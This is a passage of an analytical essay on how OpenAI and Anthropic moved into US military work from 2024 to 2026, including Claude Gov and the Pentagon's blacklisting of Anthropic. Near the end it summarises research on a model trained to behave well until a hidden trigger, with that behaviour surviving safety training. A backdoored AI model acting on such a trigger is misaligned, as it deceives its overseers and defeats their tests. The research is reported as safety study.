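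The old rule depended mainly on who the customer was and what kind of work it did, which a company can often find out before it signs a contract. To apply the new rule, OpenAI has to know what happens after the model answers, which is much harder to find out, especially on a classified network.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, since everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. He said "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He declined to say whether it covered all military use.

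The new policy may well have been clearer for someone building a homework helper, but it was vaguer for an army. OpenAI was more candid when it used "clarity" in a second sense, to mean making clear that some national security work was allowed. Felix said the company wanted to pursue national security projects that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the update gave it "the ability to have these discussions". A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old policy's use of the word "military" allowed such work.

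At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the company's work with the US government. OpenAI was helping with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to secure open-source software, and had held first talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). In remarks quoted by Futurism, she said the old policy had contained "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought ruled out uses like these.

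Makanju's description is hard to reconcile with the claim that the old wording was unclear. DARPA had announced the contest in 2023, so OpenAI seems to have begun working with a Pentagon agency while its policy banned military use. The Washington Times (2024) reported that there was confusion over whether OpenAI's projects broke the rules, and that the company rewrote them so its Pentagon work could proceed.

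Neither project required OpenAI to delete the ban. It could have kept the ban and made an exception for protecting civilian software. Veterans have left the armed forces and get their healthcare from a separate civilian department, so a ban on "military and warfare" would hardly have stopped work on suicide prevention. These were the uses that the fewest people would oppose, but deleting the ban also allowed many others.

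### How critics read the change

Lucy Suchman, who co-wrote the academics' letter against Maven, thought the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not build a weapon in the narrow sense. She told The Intercept it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a fighting system while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons, because the command network is part of what makes a weapon work. The example of the commander's address illustrates her point.

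Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, co-wrote a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use. She thought the new policy replaced safety with legality as the standard, and much of what armies do is lawful. Because language models make things up and carry biases, she expected their use in war to make operations less precise and kill more civilians. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, asked how OpenAI would enforce such vague language, and found the timing notable because armed forces were using AI to choose targets in Gaza.

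Khlaaf's objection depends on what the model is used for. A sentence it invents could get a family killed if it appears in a report on who is inside a house, but would only waste someone's time in a procurement form. The old ban covered both uses, at least on paper. Under the new one, OpenAI would have to distinguish between them, and critics had little reason to trust it to do so when it would not say how it interpreted its own rule.

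### The statement of October 2024

OpenAI moved closer to the Pentagon during 2024. It partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy software quickly, and in August Microsoft and Palantir arranged to offer OpenAI's GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies on classified systems. Lazzaro (2024) noted in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that a list of 83 Pentagon contracts for generative AI did not name OpenAI, but that its work could be hidden inside deals with other companies.

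OpenAI set out a general position on 24 October 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that countries sharing their values should understand how the technology could "help protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". It mentioned its work with DARPA and a bioscience research partnership with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. It said it might next take on tasks such as translation and summarisation, which would probably cover the earlier example of the analyst with 200 reports.

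In January OpenAI had defended a few projects that almost anyone would like. Now it presented national security work as part of its mission. Its own product policy and national security teams would check each proposal against the usage policy and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. The values are too general to rule out much, and no outsider took part in the process. The statement also repeated the ban on using OpenAI's technology to harm people, which is hard to reconcile with deterring adversaries, since an army deters an enemy by being able to harm it.

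### The Anduril partnership

On 4 December 2024 Anduril, an American company that makes drones, interceptors and other weapons, announced a partnership with OpenAI to improve defences against drones. Anduril also makes Lattice, software that combines data from many sensors and helps operators control the machines. According to the press release reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations, and "explore" how the models could pull together urgent data, reduce operators' workload and improve their picture of what was in the air.

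Such a system must first identify what is approaching. An operator at a base may have seconds to decide whether a dot on a screen is a bird, a friendly aircraft or a drone with explosives, and a swarm can present dozens of dots at once. The companies said they aimed to "detect, assess and respond" to threats in real time. Responding can mean shooting, but they did not say which steps a language model would perform, or whether it would recommend when to fire.

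The agreement's one concrete limit was that OpenAI's technology would not be used with Anduril's other weapons systems (Somerville and Seetharaman, 2024, *OpenAI enters Silicon Valley's hot new biz*). The press release warned that the United States could lose its lead to China, the same race argument that had persuaded others to support defence work.

### Staff objections

OpenAI's employees began objecting on internal forums the same day. The Washington Post saw some of their messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarised them. Employees asked for more openness and doubted that OpenAI could limit its technology to use against drones and prevent its use against crewed aircraft. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about the company's reputation. Some employees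 supported the deal.

Executives replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems. They added that democratically elected governments needed the best technology, because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. This is a fair objection to the executives' argument about democracy, though it would be weaker if the system stayed at American bases. Altman said OpenAI was proud to help protect the people who "risk their lives to keep our families and our country safe".

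The protest was much smaller than the one over Maven. There was no petition on the scale of Google's, nobody seems to have resigned publicly over Anduril, and OpenAI did not withdraw from the partnership. OpenAI's employees were objecting to work on stopping drones from killing soldiers, which is easier to defend than helping drones find people, as Maven did. Outside the company, Emelia Probasco of CSET argued for such partnerships in a Washington Post article, which CSET's *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024) promoted.

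### Is "defensive" a stable limit?

Shooting down an attack drone is one of the clearest cases of defence in war, because the drone has no crew and destroying it may save the people it was flying towards. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also exempts many operator-supervised defences of this kind from senior review. If OpenAI had promised to do no more than help protect bases from drones, outsiders could have understood the promise and, with enough access, checked whether OpenAI kept it.

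"Defensive" is harder to apply to a company's policy than to one machine, because the same technology can also support an attack. Software that distinguishes drones from birds can be retrained to distinguish bombers from airliners. The employees' question about crewed aircraft was reasonable, because the press release listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats that American forces face, even though the project itself was about drones. An air defence battery that protects a city can also protect an airfield from which bombers take off, or travel with an invading army. Cyber defence has the same problem, because a tool that finds flaws for a program's owner to repair also finds flaws that an attacker could use.

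OpenAI's own rules made this harder because they prohibited customers from destroying property, which includes drones. The company presumably meant wrongful destruction, but it did not write that into the policy. When the US Army chose Lattice for counter-drone work in 2025, an international database counted live-fire interceptions as an AI incident, partly because they harmed property (OECD, *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations*, 2025). It is not publicly known whether that system used any OpenAI models.

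The limit on using OpenAI's models in Anduril's other weapons was firmer than the word "defensive", because it named products that an auditor could check for the models. But it covered only one contract, and the two companies could renegotiate it.

OpenAI later gave up the distinction as a general rule. In principles for national security work published in July 2026, it rejected "a categorical distinction between offense and defense", arguing that the same capability can be either, depending on its purpose and context. Its employees had made the same point in December 2024 as a reason for caution, but OpenAI accepted more work after agreeing with them. The principles required human judgment over the use of force but did not categorically exclude offensive operations or help with targeting.

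OpenAI's usage policy, in force since 20 November 2026, still prohibits developing, buying or using weapons, but the ban is weaker because OpenAI can grant exceptions to partners it chooses. National security and intelligence work now needs OpenAI's approval.

### What safety researchers said

The January deletion alarmed AI safety advocates, according to Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects*. The critics quoted by name in The Intercept worried about errors, civilian deaths and accountability, and none of their remarks there concerned losing control of advanced AI. Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, was the closest of them to the AI safety field.

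There is little public record of what OpenAI's own safety researchers thought about military work. The Superalignment team does not seem to have commented publicly on the edit. When Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, he complained that safety had come second to products but did not mention military work. Lazzaro could not tell whether that year's departures were related to military work, since most of those who left gave only routine explanations. The published accounts of the Anduril dispute do not establish whether any of the objectors worked on safety.

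The researchers' silence is poor evidence that they approved, because until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Some researchers may also have thought, as Yudkowsky had in 2003, that AI unable to improve itself was a matter for ordinary politics, and that a chatbot for summarising reports was not what they had joined OpenAI to worry about. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Superalignment team, did speak publicly in June 2024, but he called for a government superintelligence project.

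## Anthropic begins defence work, 2024 to 2025

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Anduril in December 2024, Anthropic's model Claude was already available to the Pentagon on a network for secret information. Seven former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company was known for taking the dangers of AI more seriously than its competitors did. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the company started preparing for government work in 2023, the year it launched Claude.

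### The exceptions of June 2024

Anthropic's early rules made no exception for armed forces. Its *Acceptable Use Policy*, in force from September 2023, prohibited customers from using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". It also prohibited covertly tracking or targeting people, and gave "battlefield management applications" as an example.

A new version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June 2024. It kept the bans on weapons and battlefield management but dropped "utilize" from the weapons clause. It also let Anthropic agree different limits with "certain governmental customers", depending on their public mission and legal powers. Anthropic itself would judge whether the contract and other safeguards adequately addressed the possible harm.

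Anthropic described the exceptions to its usage restrictions in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, whereas OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use that January without announcing it. Selected agencies could now use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, uncovering covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. It kept its restrictions on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and "the design or use of weapons". For the time being, the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in Anthropic's safety rules that excluded any model it thought would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

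Few people would object to those examples, but a warning meant for diplomats can also help to choose targets. OpenAI's new policy had raised the same problem.

### Palantir and Amazon

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which had taken over some of Google's work on Maven. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024), agencies would use Claude with Palantir's products to find patterns in large datasets, review documents and prepare for operations in urgent situations. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Anthropic's head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, as saying Claude would help spy agencies and military officials process data far more effectively.

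Anthropic supplied Claude, Amazon ran the computers, and Palantir supplied the software through which officials used the model. Palantir's system had the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 accreditation, which covers information classified up to "secret", one level below top secret. An analyst could now ask Claude to sort thousands of classified reports, which nobody may paste into a public chatbot.

This put two companies between Anthropic and the people using its model. Anthropic wrote in its terms that it would fit its restrictions to each agency, partly according to "the extent of the agency's willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue". That is a weak test, because an agency can be willing to talk and still not reveal what it does on a secret network.

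Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. Microsoft and Palantir had arranged to offer OpenAI's GPT-4 on classified systems three months earlier, so the claim may hold only if models offered through resellers are excluded. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that Claude was until recently the only large language model publicly known to be running in the Pentagon's classified environment.

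### Claude Gov and the Top Secret clearance

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency.

Anthropic built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. The Pentagon had been using them through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, and the company announced them on 6 June. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". They were also better at the languages and cybersecurity data that agencies cared about. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public sector business, told customers that the company had built the models by "understanding their operational needs", according to Nextgov's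 *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

Anthropic suggested using Claude Gov for strategic planning and operational support as well as intelligence analysis, which went well beyond the examples from a year earlier. Anthropic's lawyers later said that Claude Gov was less likely to refuse requests about military operations, so the company had loosened restrictions in the model's training as well as in the contract.

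Anthropic had also given up most of its ability to monitor use. The commercial version of Claude has software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the software for Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. The court found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

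The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. The usage limits were in force when officials granted the clearance, and the court concluded that the Pentagon did not then see those limits as a security risk. In June 2025 Claude received the highest level of cloud security approval for unclassified government work, and in July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also said that month that Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, would give Claude access to more than 10,000 staff, whose research included nuclear deterrence.

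Claude did not control any weapons. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to anything that could carry out a command in the physical world.

### Which uses Anthropic allowed

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon became much more permissive between 2023 and January 2026. The last column below uses the district court's account of the policy the Pentagon's platform suppliers had agreed to.

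| Use | Public policy, September 2023 | Government exceptions, June 2024 | Pentagon policy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | No exception for governments | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
| Breaking into computer systems | Prohibited | "Malicious cyber operations" prohibited | Offensive cyber operations allowed |
| Collecting intelligence | Covert tracking of people prohibited | No exception | Some collection allowed |
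| Surveillance of Americans | Covert tracking of anyone prohibited | Domestic surveillance prohibited | Mass surveillance prohibited |
| Weapons | Prohibited | Design and use prohibited | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited |

The Pentagon policy of January 2026 had other limits, but Anthropic was willing to give up most of them in talks that began the previous autumn.

Offensive cyber operations were the biggest addition. An ordinary reader of the 2024 announcement would have expected Anthropic to refuse such work, although someone could argue that hacking under lawful orders was never "malicious". A cyber operation can also do physical damage. If Claude helps write code that shuts down a power station during a war, people may die even though nobody has used an autonomous weapon.

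Anthropic's lawyers wrote that the company's policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. The 2023 and 2024 policies contain neither phrase, but their general bans on covert tracking and weapons would have covered both practices, so the two limits were what remained of much broader rules.

Anthropic's restrictions also allowed many uses. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not protect foreigners, and it may not stop an agency from investigating one American at a time. An officer could ask Claude to rank targets as long as a person decided which to attack. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". That definition may not cover weapons that an operator can override, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts as autonomous.

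Anthropic's surveillance rule was still stricter than that of its main competitor, OpenAI, which prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* pointed out that this wording might permit any legal monitoring.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, a month before the Palantir announcement. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for medicine and economic growth, but it also contains the argument he later gave for Anthropic's defence work. He expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. He thought both sides in a conflict could use it, and that it was likely to be very good at surveillance and propaganda, which autocrats rely on.

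He concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. His "current guess" at the best way to achieve this was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

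Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell. He thought even a temporary lead might be enough if the coalition could make it last. Leopold Aschenbrenner had called for an American government project that June, whereas Amodei wanted several countries to hold the lead, with private companies working closely with their governments. Amodei warned that the plan would be very difficult and take "extraordinarily wise decisions".

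Amodei's fear of autocracy is the best supported part of the argument. He later argued, as Russell had about autonomous weapons, that AI would carry out orders that people might refuse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it strange to help build American weapons to counter this danger, since Amodei concedes that the people most likely to suffer from the Chinese government's AI are Chinese. The objection is fair about repression inside China, since American weapons would not obviously free anyone there. But Amodei also feared that a country with a large lead in AI could conquer others, and Taiwan has good reason to worry about that.

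The coalition Amodei had in mind is harder to believe in. The United States has set up a partnership close to this, called Pax Silica, to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI, and the European Union joined in June 2026, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). However, the American government has asked its partners to coordinate their export controls while letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist quoted in CEPA's *Pax Silica*, described this as Washington exempting itself from the discipline it expects of the coalition.

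Allies also depend on Washington for access to the best models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that an improvised licensing system was creating uncertainty abroad and that the European Commission was still trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. If one member of the coalition decides which others may use the technology, that member holds the lead more than the coalition does.

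Anthropic was supplying the military part of the strategy to a government that had not adopted the rest. Anthropic could not make it do so. Amodei has campaigned against chip sales to China, comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but the government still allowed some.

The plan to share AI's benefits also has a weakness, because countries could put the AI they receive to military use. Amodei likened the plan to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had built and the United States had supplied with heavy water. A general AI model would be even harder to limit to peaceful uses than a reactor, unless the coalition kept the model on its own computers and could cut countries off. A government that accepted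 AI on those terms would have to trust the coalition never to cut it off.

Adversaries also might not give up. Amodei expected them to see that they could not win, but Hendrycks and colleagues argued a few months later that China would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeded. The entente strategy is most dangerous while the coalition is clearly pulling ahead and its opponents can still act to stop it.

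Max Tegmark objected in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition might not be able to control what it built. He called the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Amodei takes loss of control seriously, and a large enough lead could give the coalition time for safety work, as it does in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. But he wanted the coalition to get its lead partly by "scaling quickly", which would leave less time for that work.

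### Limits for democracies

In February 2025, after an AI summit in Paris, Anthropic repeated that democracies needed to keep the lead. When Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, his company had been supplying the Pentagon for more than a year and was arguing with it about usage limits. He still ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger. He wrote that Anthropic supplied intelligence and defence agencies in the United States and allied democracies because AI should help democracies resist autocracies, and that he saw no other way. But he ranked democracies with advanced AI as the second greatest danger, and compared them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects.

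He reasoned that armies and intelligence agencies normally need many people to cooperate, so they are hard to use against their own citizens. Because AI needs few people to operate, it could make that protection useless. He said democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries".

Amodei applied the rule to four uses of AI. He considered it entirely illegitimate for a government to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people. He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons or the use of AI to plan strategy, because democracies might need both to defend themselves, but he asked for great caution and for oversight, perhaps by courts or legislatures. His main fear about autonomous weapons was "having too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that a handful of people could operate a drone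 army without anyone else's consent.

On surveillance, he disputed the claim that existing law was enough. The US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. In the past nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out which citizens were disloyal. This is a good argument against relying on "any lawful use" as a limit, because existing law rests on the assumption that large-scale surveillance would be too much work.

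The limits in the essay do not match those in Anthropic's contracts. Propaganda is an absolute limit in the essay but was not one of the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop in 2026. Autonomous weapons were one of those two, although the essay treats them as sometimes legitimate. Amodei's statement of February 2026 explains part of the difference. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them and proper guardrails did not exist. The contractual ban could therefore be temporary. The signatories of the 2018 pledge, by contrast, believed that a machine should never decide to kill, however reliable it was.

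Amodei also named AI companies, including his own, among the possible dangers, and wanted careful scrutiny of their connections with governments. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements". It is consistent in that Amodei still wanted democracies to win, but in 2024 he had written much more about how a coalition could gain military superiority than about how to stop its members from abusing it.

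### Objections from the AI safety community

People who worry about AI disliked this work for different reasons. Some thought it would speed up the race, because a Pentagon that depended on frontier models would want better ones, and China would respond to what it saw the Pentagon buying. Tegmark described a growing split in the AI safety community, in which one camp regards superintelligence as inevitable and wants its own group to build it first. Anthropic's critics see the company as the leading example of that camp.

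A defender can reply that Anthropic's defence contracts did not start the race. Meta had made its Llama models available to American defence users shortly before the Palantir announcement, and OpenAI was seeking closer ties with the Pentagon. Document analysis for intelligence officers also does little to bring superintelligence nearer. The objection is stronger against the entente strategy as a whole, which openly aims for military superiority and gives Chinese leaders a reason to fear losing.

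Others worried that if the company best known for caution sold to armed forces, researchers elsewhere would find it harder to argue that a careful company should refuse. Kuipers had made a similar point about refusing grants. OpenAI partnered with Anduril a month after the Palantir announcement, and Google dropped its promise not to build weapons two months after that. Both companies had other reasons, and there is no evidence that either was following Anthropic, but it had become unusual for a frontier lab to stay out of defence work. Anthropic's staff do not seem to have protested publicly.

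*Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the more practical objection that Anthropic could not guarantee harmless use through a policy, especially on Amazon hardware that it did not control and could not inspect. The court's findings two years later largely confirmed this. The writer also thought Anthropic had revealed that by AI safety it meant preventing only unintended harm. That is too strong, because a ban on mass surveillance covers something a government would do deliberately, but the claim does describe the change from a general ban on weapons to a ban on those that act without human oversight.

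Dependence on a large customer was another worry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that critics of the 2026 essay also pointed to the company's Pentagon contract and its links with Palantir. But Anthropic has sometimes turned down revenue. Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the maximum value of the 2025 Pentagon award.

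The Pentagon came to depend on Claude too. According to Anthropic's complaint, an official said during the 2026 dispute, "we need them and we need them now". But the relationship was unequal because the US government, unlike an ordinary customer, could respond to terms it disliked by threatening Anthropic's business with everyone else, as it did in 2026.

The objection about trusting one government became more serious after Anthropic began defence work. The company wrote its June 2024 exceptions under President Biden, but most of its expansion into defence took place under President Trump. Its terms relied on agencies acting within their legal authority, which a new administration can interpret differently without changing the contract. Amodei's argument was about democracies in general, but Anthropic had built Claude Gov exclusively for the national security agencies of one country, so the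 limits had to work under any government that country elected.

### Influence from inside

Anthropic's supporters reply, as Allen did to Google's employees in 2018, that the armed forces will use AI anyway and should get it from people who care about safety. They say a company such as Anthropic can supply a more reliable model, insist on limits, learn what the military needs and explain what the technology cannot yet do. Built In, a technology site, reported that Anthropic considered Claude well suited to defence work because of its safety testing and strict rules on use.

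The argument about reliability is plausible for everyday work. An intelligence report with fewer invented facts is better for everyone, including people who might otherwise be bombed by mistake. Anthropic said it had put Claude Gov through the same safety tests as its other models. Those tests can't replace monitoring, however, and nobody has published a comparison of how Claude and its rivals perform on classified military tasks. It is unclear how soon another company would have taken Claude's place, since for a long time no other language model was publicly known to be in use on classified networks. If the Pentagon would otherwise have gone another year after 2024 without such a model, Anthropic sped up its adoption of AI as well as making it safer.

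The best evidence of influence is that the Pentagon's usage policy included the two limits from the start. Agencies accepted them, gave Anthropic only positive feedback about Claude's performance, and did not demand their removal until autumn 2025. For over a year, the US armed forces had therefore agreed by contract not to use their main language model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which was more than any outside campaigner had obtained.

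The promise may not have changed anyone's behaviour, because the Pentagon may have had no plans to use Claude in either way. Meanwhile, Anthropic had given way on much else, including offensive cyber operations, which it had apparently excluded in 2024. Kuipers had described a similar slide among colleagues who took defence grants. Amodei also offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, the kind of influence his supporters had in mind, but the Pentagon had not accepted by February 2026.

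Amodei told officials several times that Anthropic would help them move to another company if they found its terms unacceptable. The offer gave Anthropic more influence by making his refusal more credible, but it also reminded the Pentagon that it could get rid of the limits by changing supplier.

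## Anthropic against the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would first have to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract terms about the two bans. Judge Rita Lin described the talks in her August 2026 decision in Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The two sides agree on most of the facts she gave.

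### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei argued against autonomous warfare mainly on engineering grounds. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and did not believe it could do such work reliably, and a mistake could kill people. The company told the court that language models sometimes give responses their makers did not intend, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

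Amodei's case against mass surveillance was only partly about reliability. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, a fault that better training could fix. But Amodei also argued, as he had in his January essay, that AI allows kinds of surveillance lawmakers never foresaw. For example, US agencies can buy phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts can follow a few dozen people through such records, but a model could follow millions and record whom each one meets. A contract that allowed any lawful use would probably permit this, and a better model would make the problem worse.

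Anthropic was asking for a limit on surveillance that Congress had not enacted. It also said that giving up the two bans would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Pentagon officials therefore had some reason to think Anthropic's position was political as well as technical.

### The memorandum and the ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract to buy AI services. An exception for Anthropic would now have contradicted this order.

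The disagreement soon reached the newspapers. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei discussed autonomous weapons and surveillance in his essay and in an interview with The New York Times. Both Amodei and Michael complained in their emails about the "noise".

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

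He ended the meeting with an ultimatum. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential, which was hard to reconcile with the first threat's implication that it was too dangerous to use.

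Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in a public statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said some uses of AI could undermine democratic values, and others were beyond what the technology could do safely.

### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

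At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and said that no business working with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped those businesses from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

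On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, relying on two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the move unprecedented. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Civilian agencies had already begun to comply. The Treasury and the State Department cut off Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that if the orders stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

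On 2 March Michael wrote that Anthropic posed an "unacceptable national security threat", but he was still negotiating. On 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language with the comment, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main principle was that an elected government decides, within the law, how to use its armed forces. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials. It added that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

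The principle is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, and Michael believed that Anthropic had asked for this. By his account, the company's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the bans. They may have meant this as a concession, because a ban without exceptions would have been stricter. But an officer facing incoming missiles has no time to call a company for permission, and no armed force could plan around having to do so.

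When a limit is fixed and agreed in advance, the Pentagon knows what it is buying and can use another product for anything the limit rules out, as it had been free to do since it first accepted Anthropic's terms. "Any lawful use" is also a loose standard, because the government usually decides for itself what is lawful, often in secret. It does not exclude autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 allows once senior officials have approved them.

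The Pentagon also argued that it could not trust Anthropic. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its limits. The department would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, claimed a role in approving operations, criticised the department in the press and questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

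The fear of a remote shutdown was unfounded. Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before accepting it. Anthropic's lack of access had made its limits on use very hard to enforce, but it was the company's best defence in court. By late March Michael had stopped mentioning a shutdown, and the government's lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future version.

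This worry is harder to dismiss, because nobody can reliably tell from a large model's internal numbers how it will behave. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic showed that they could train a model to behave well until it saw a hidden trigger, and that standard safety training did not remove the bad behaviour. The Pentagon's tests might miss something similar. But any AI company could train a model this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. It never claimed to have found tampering.

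### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

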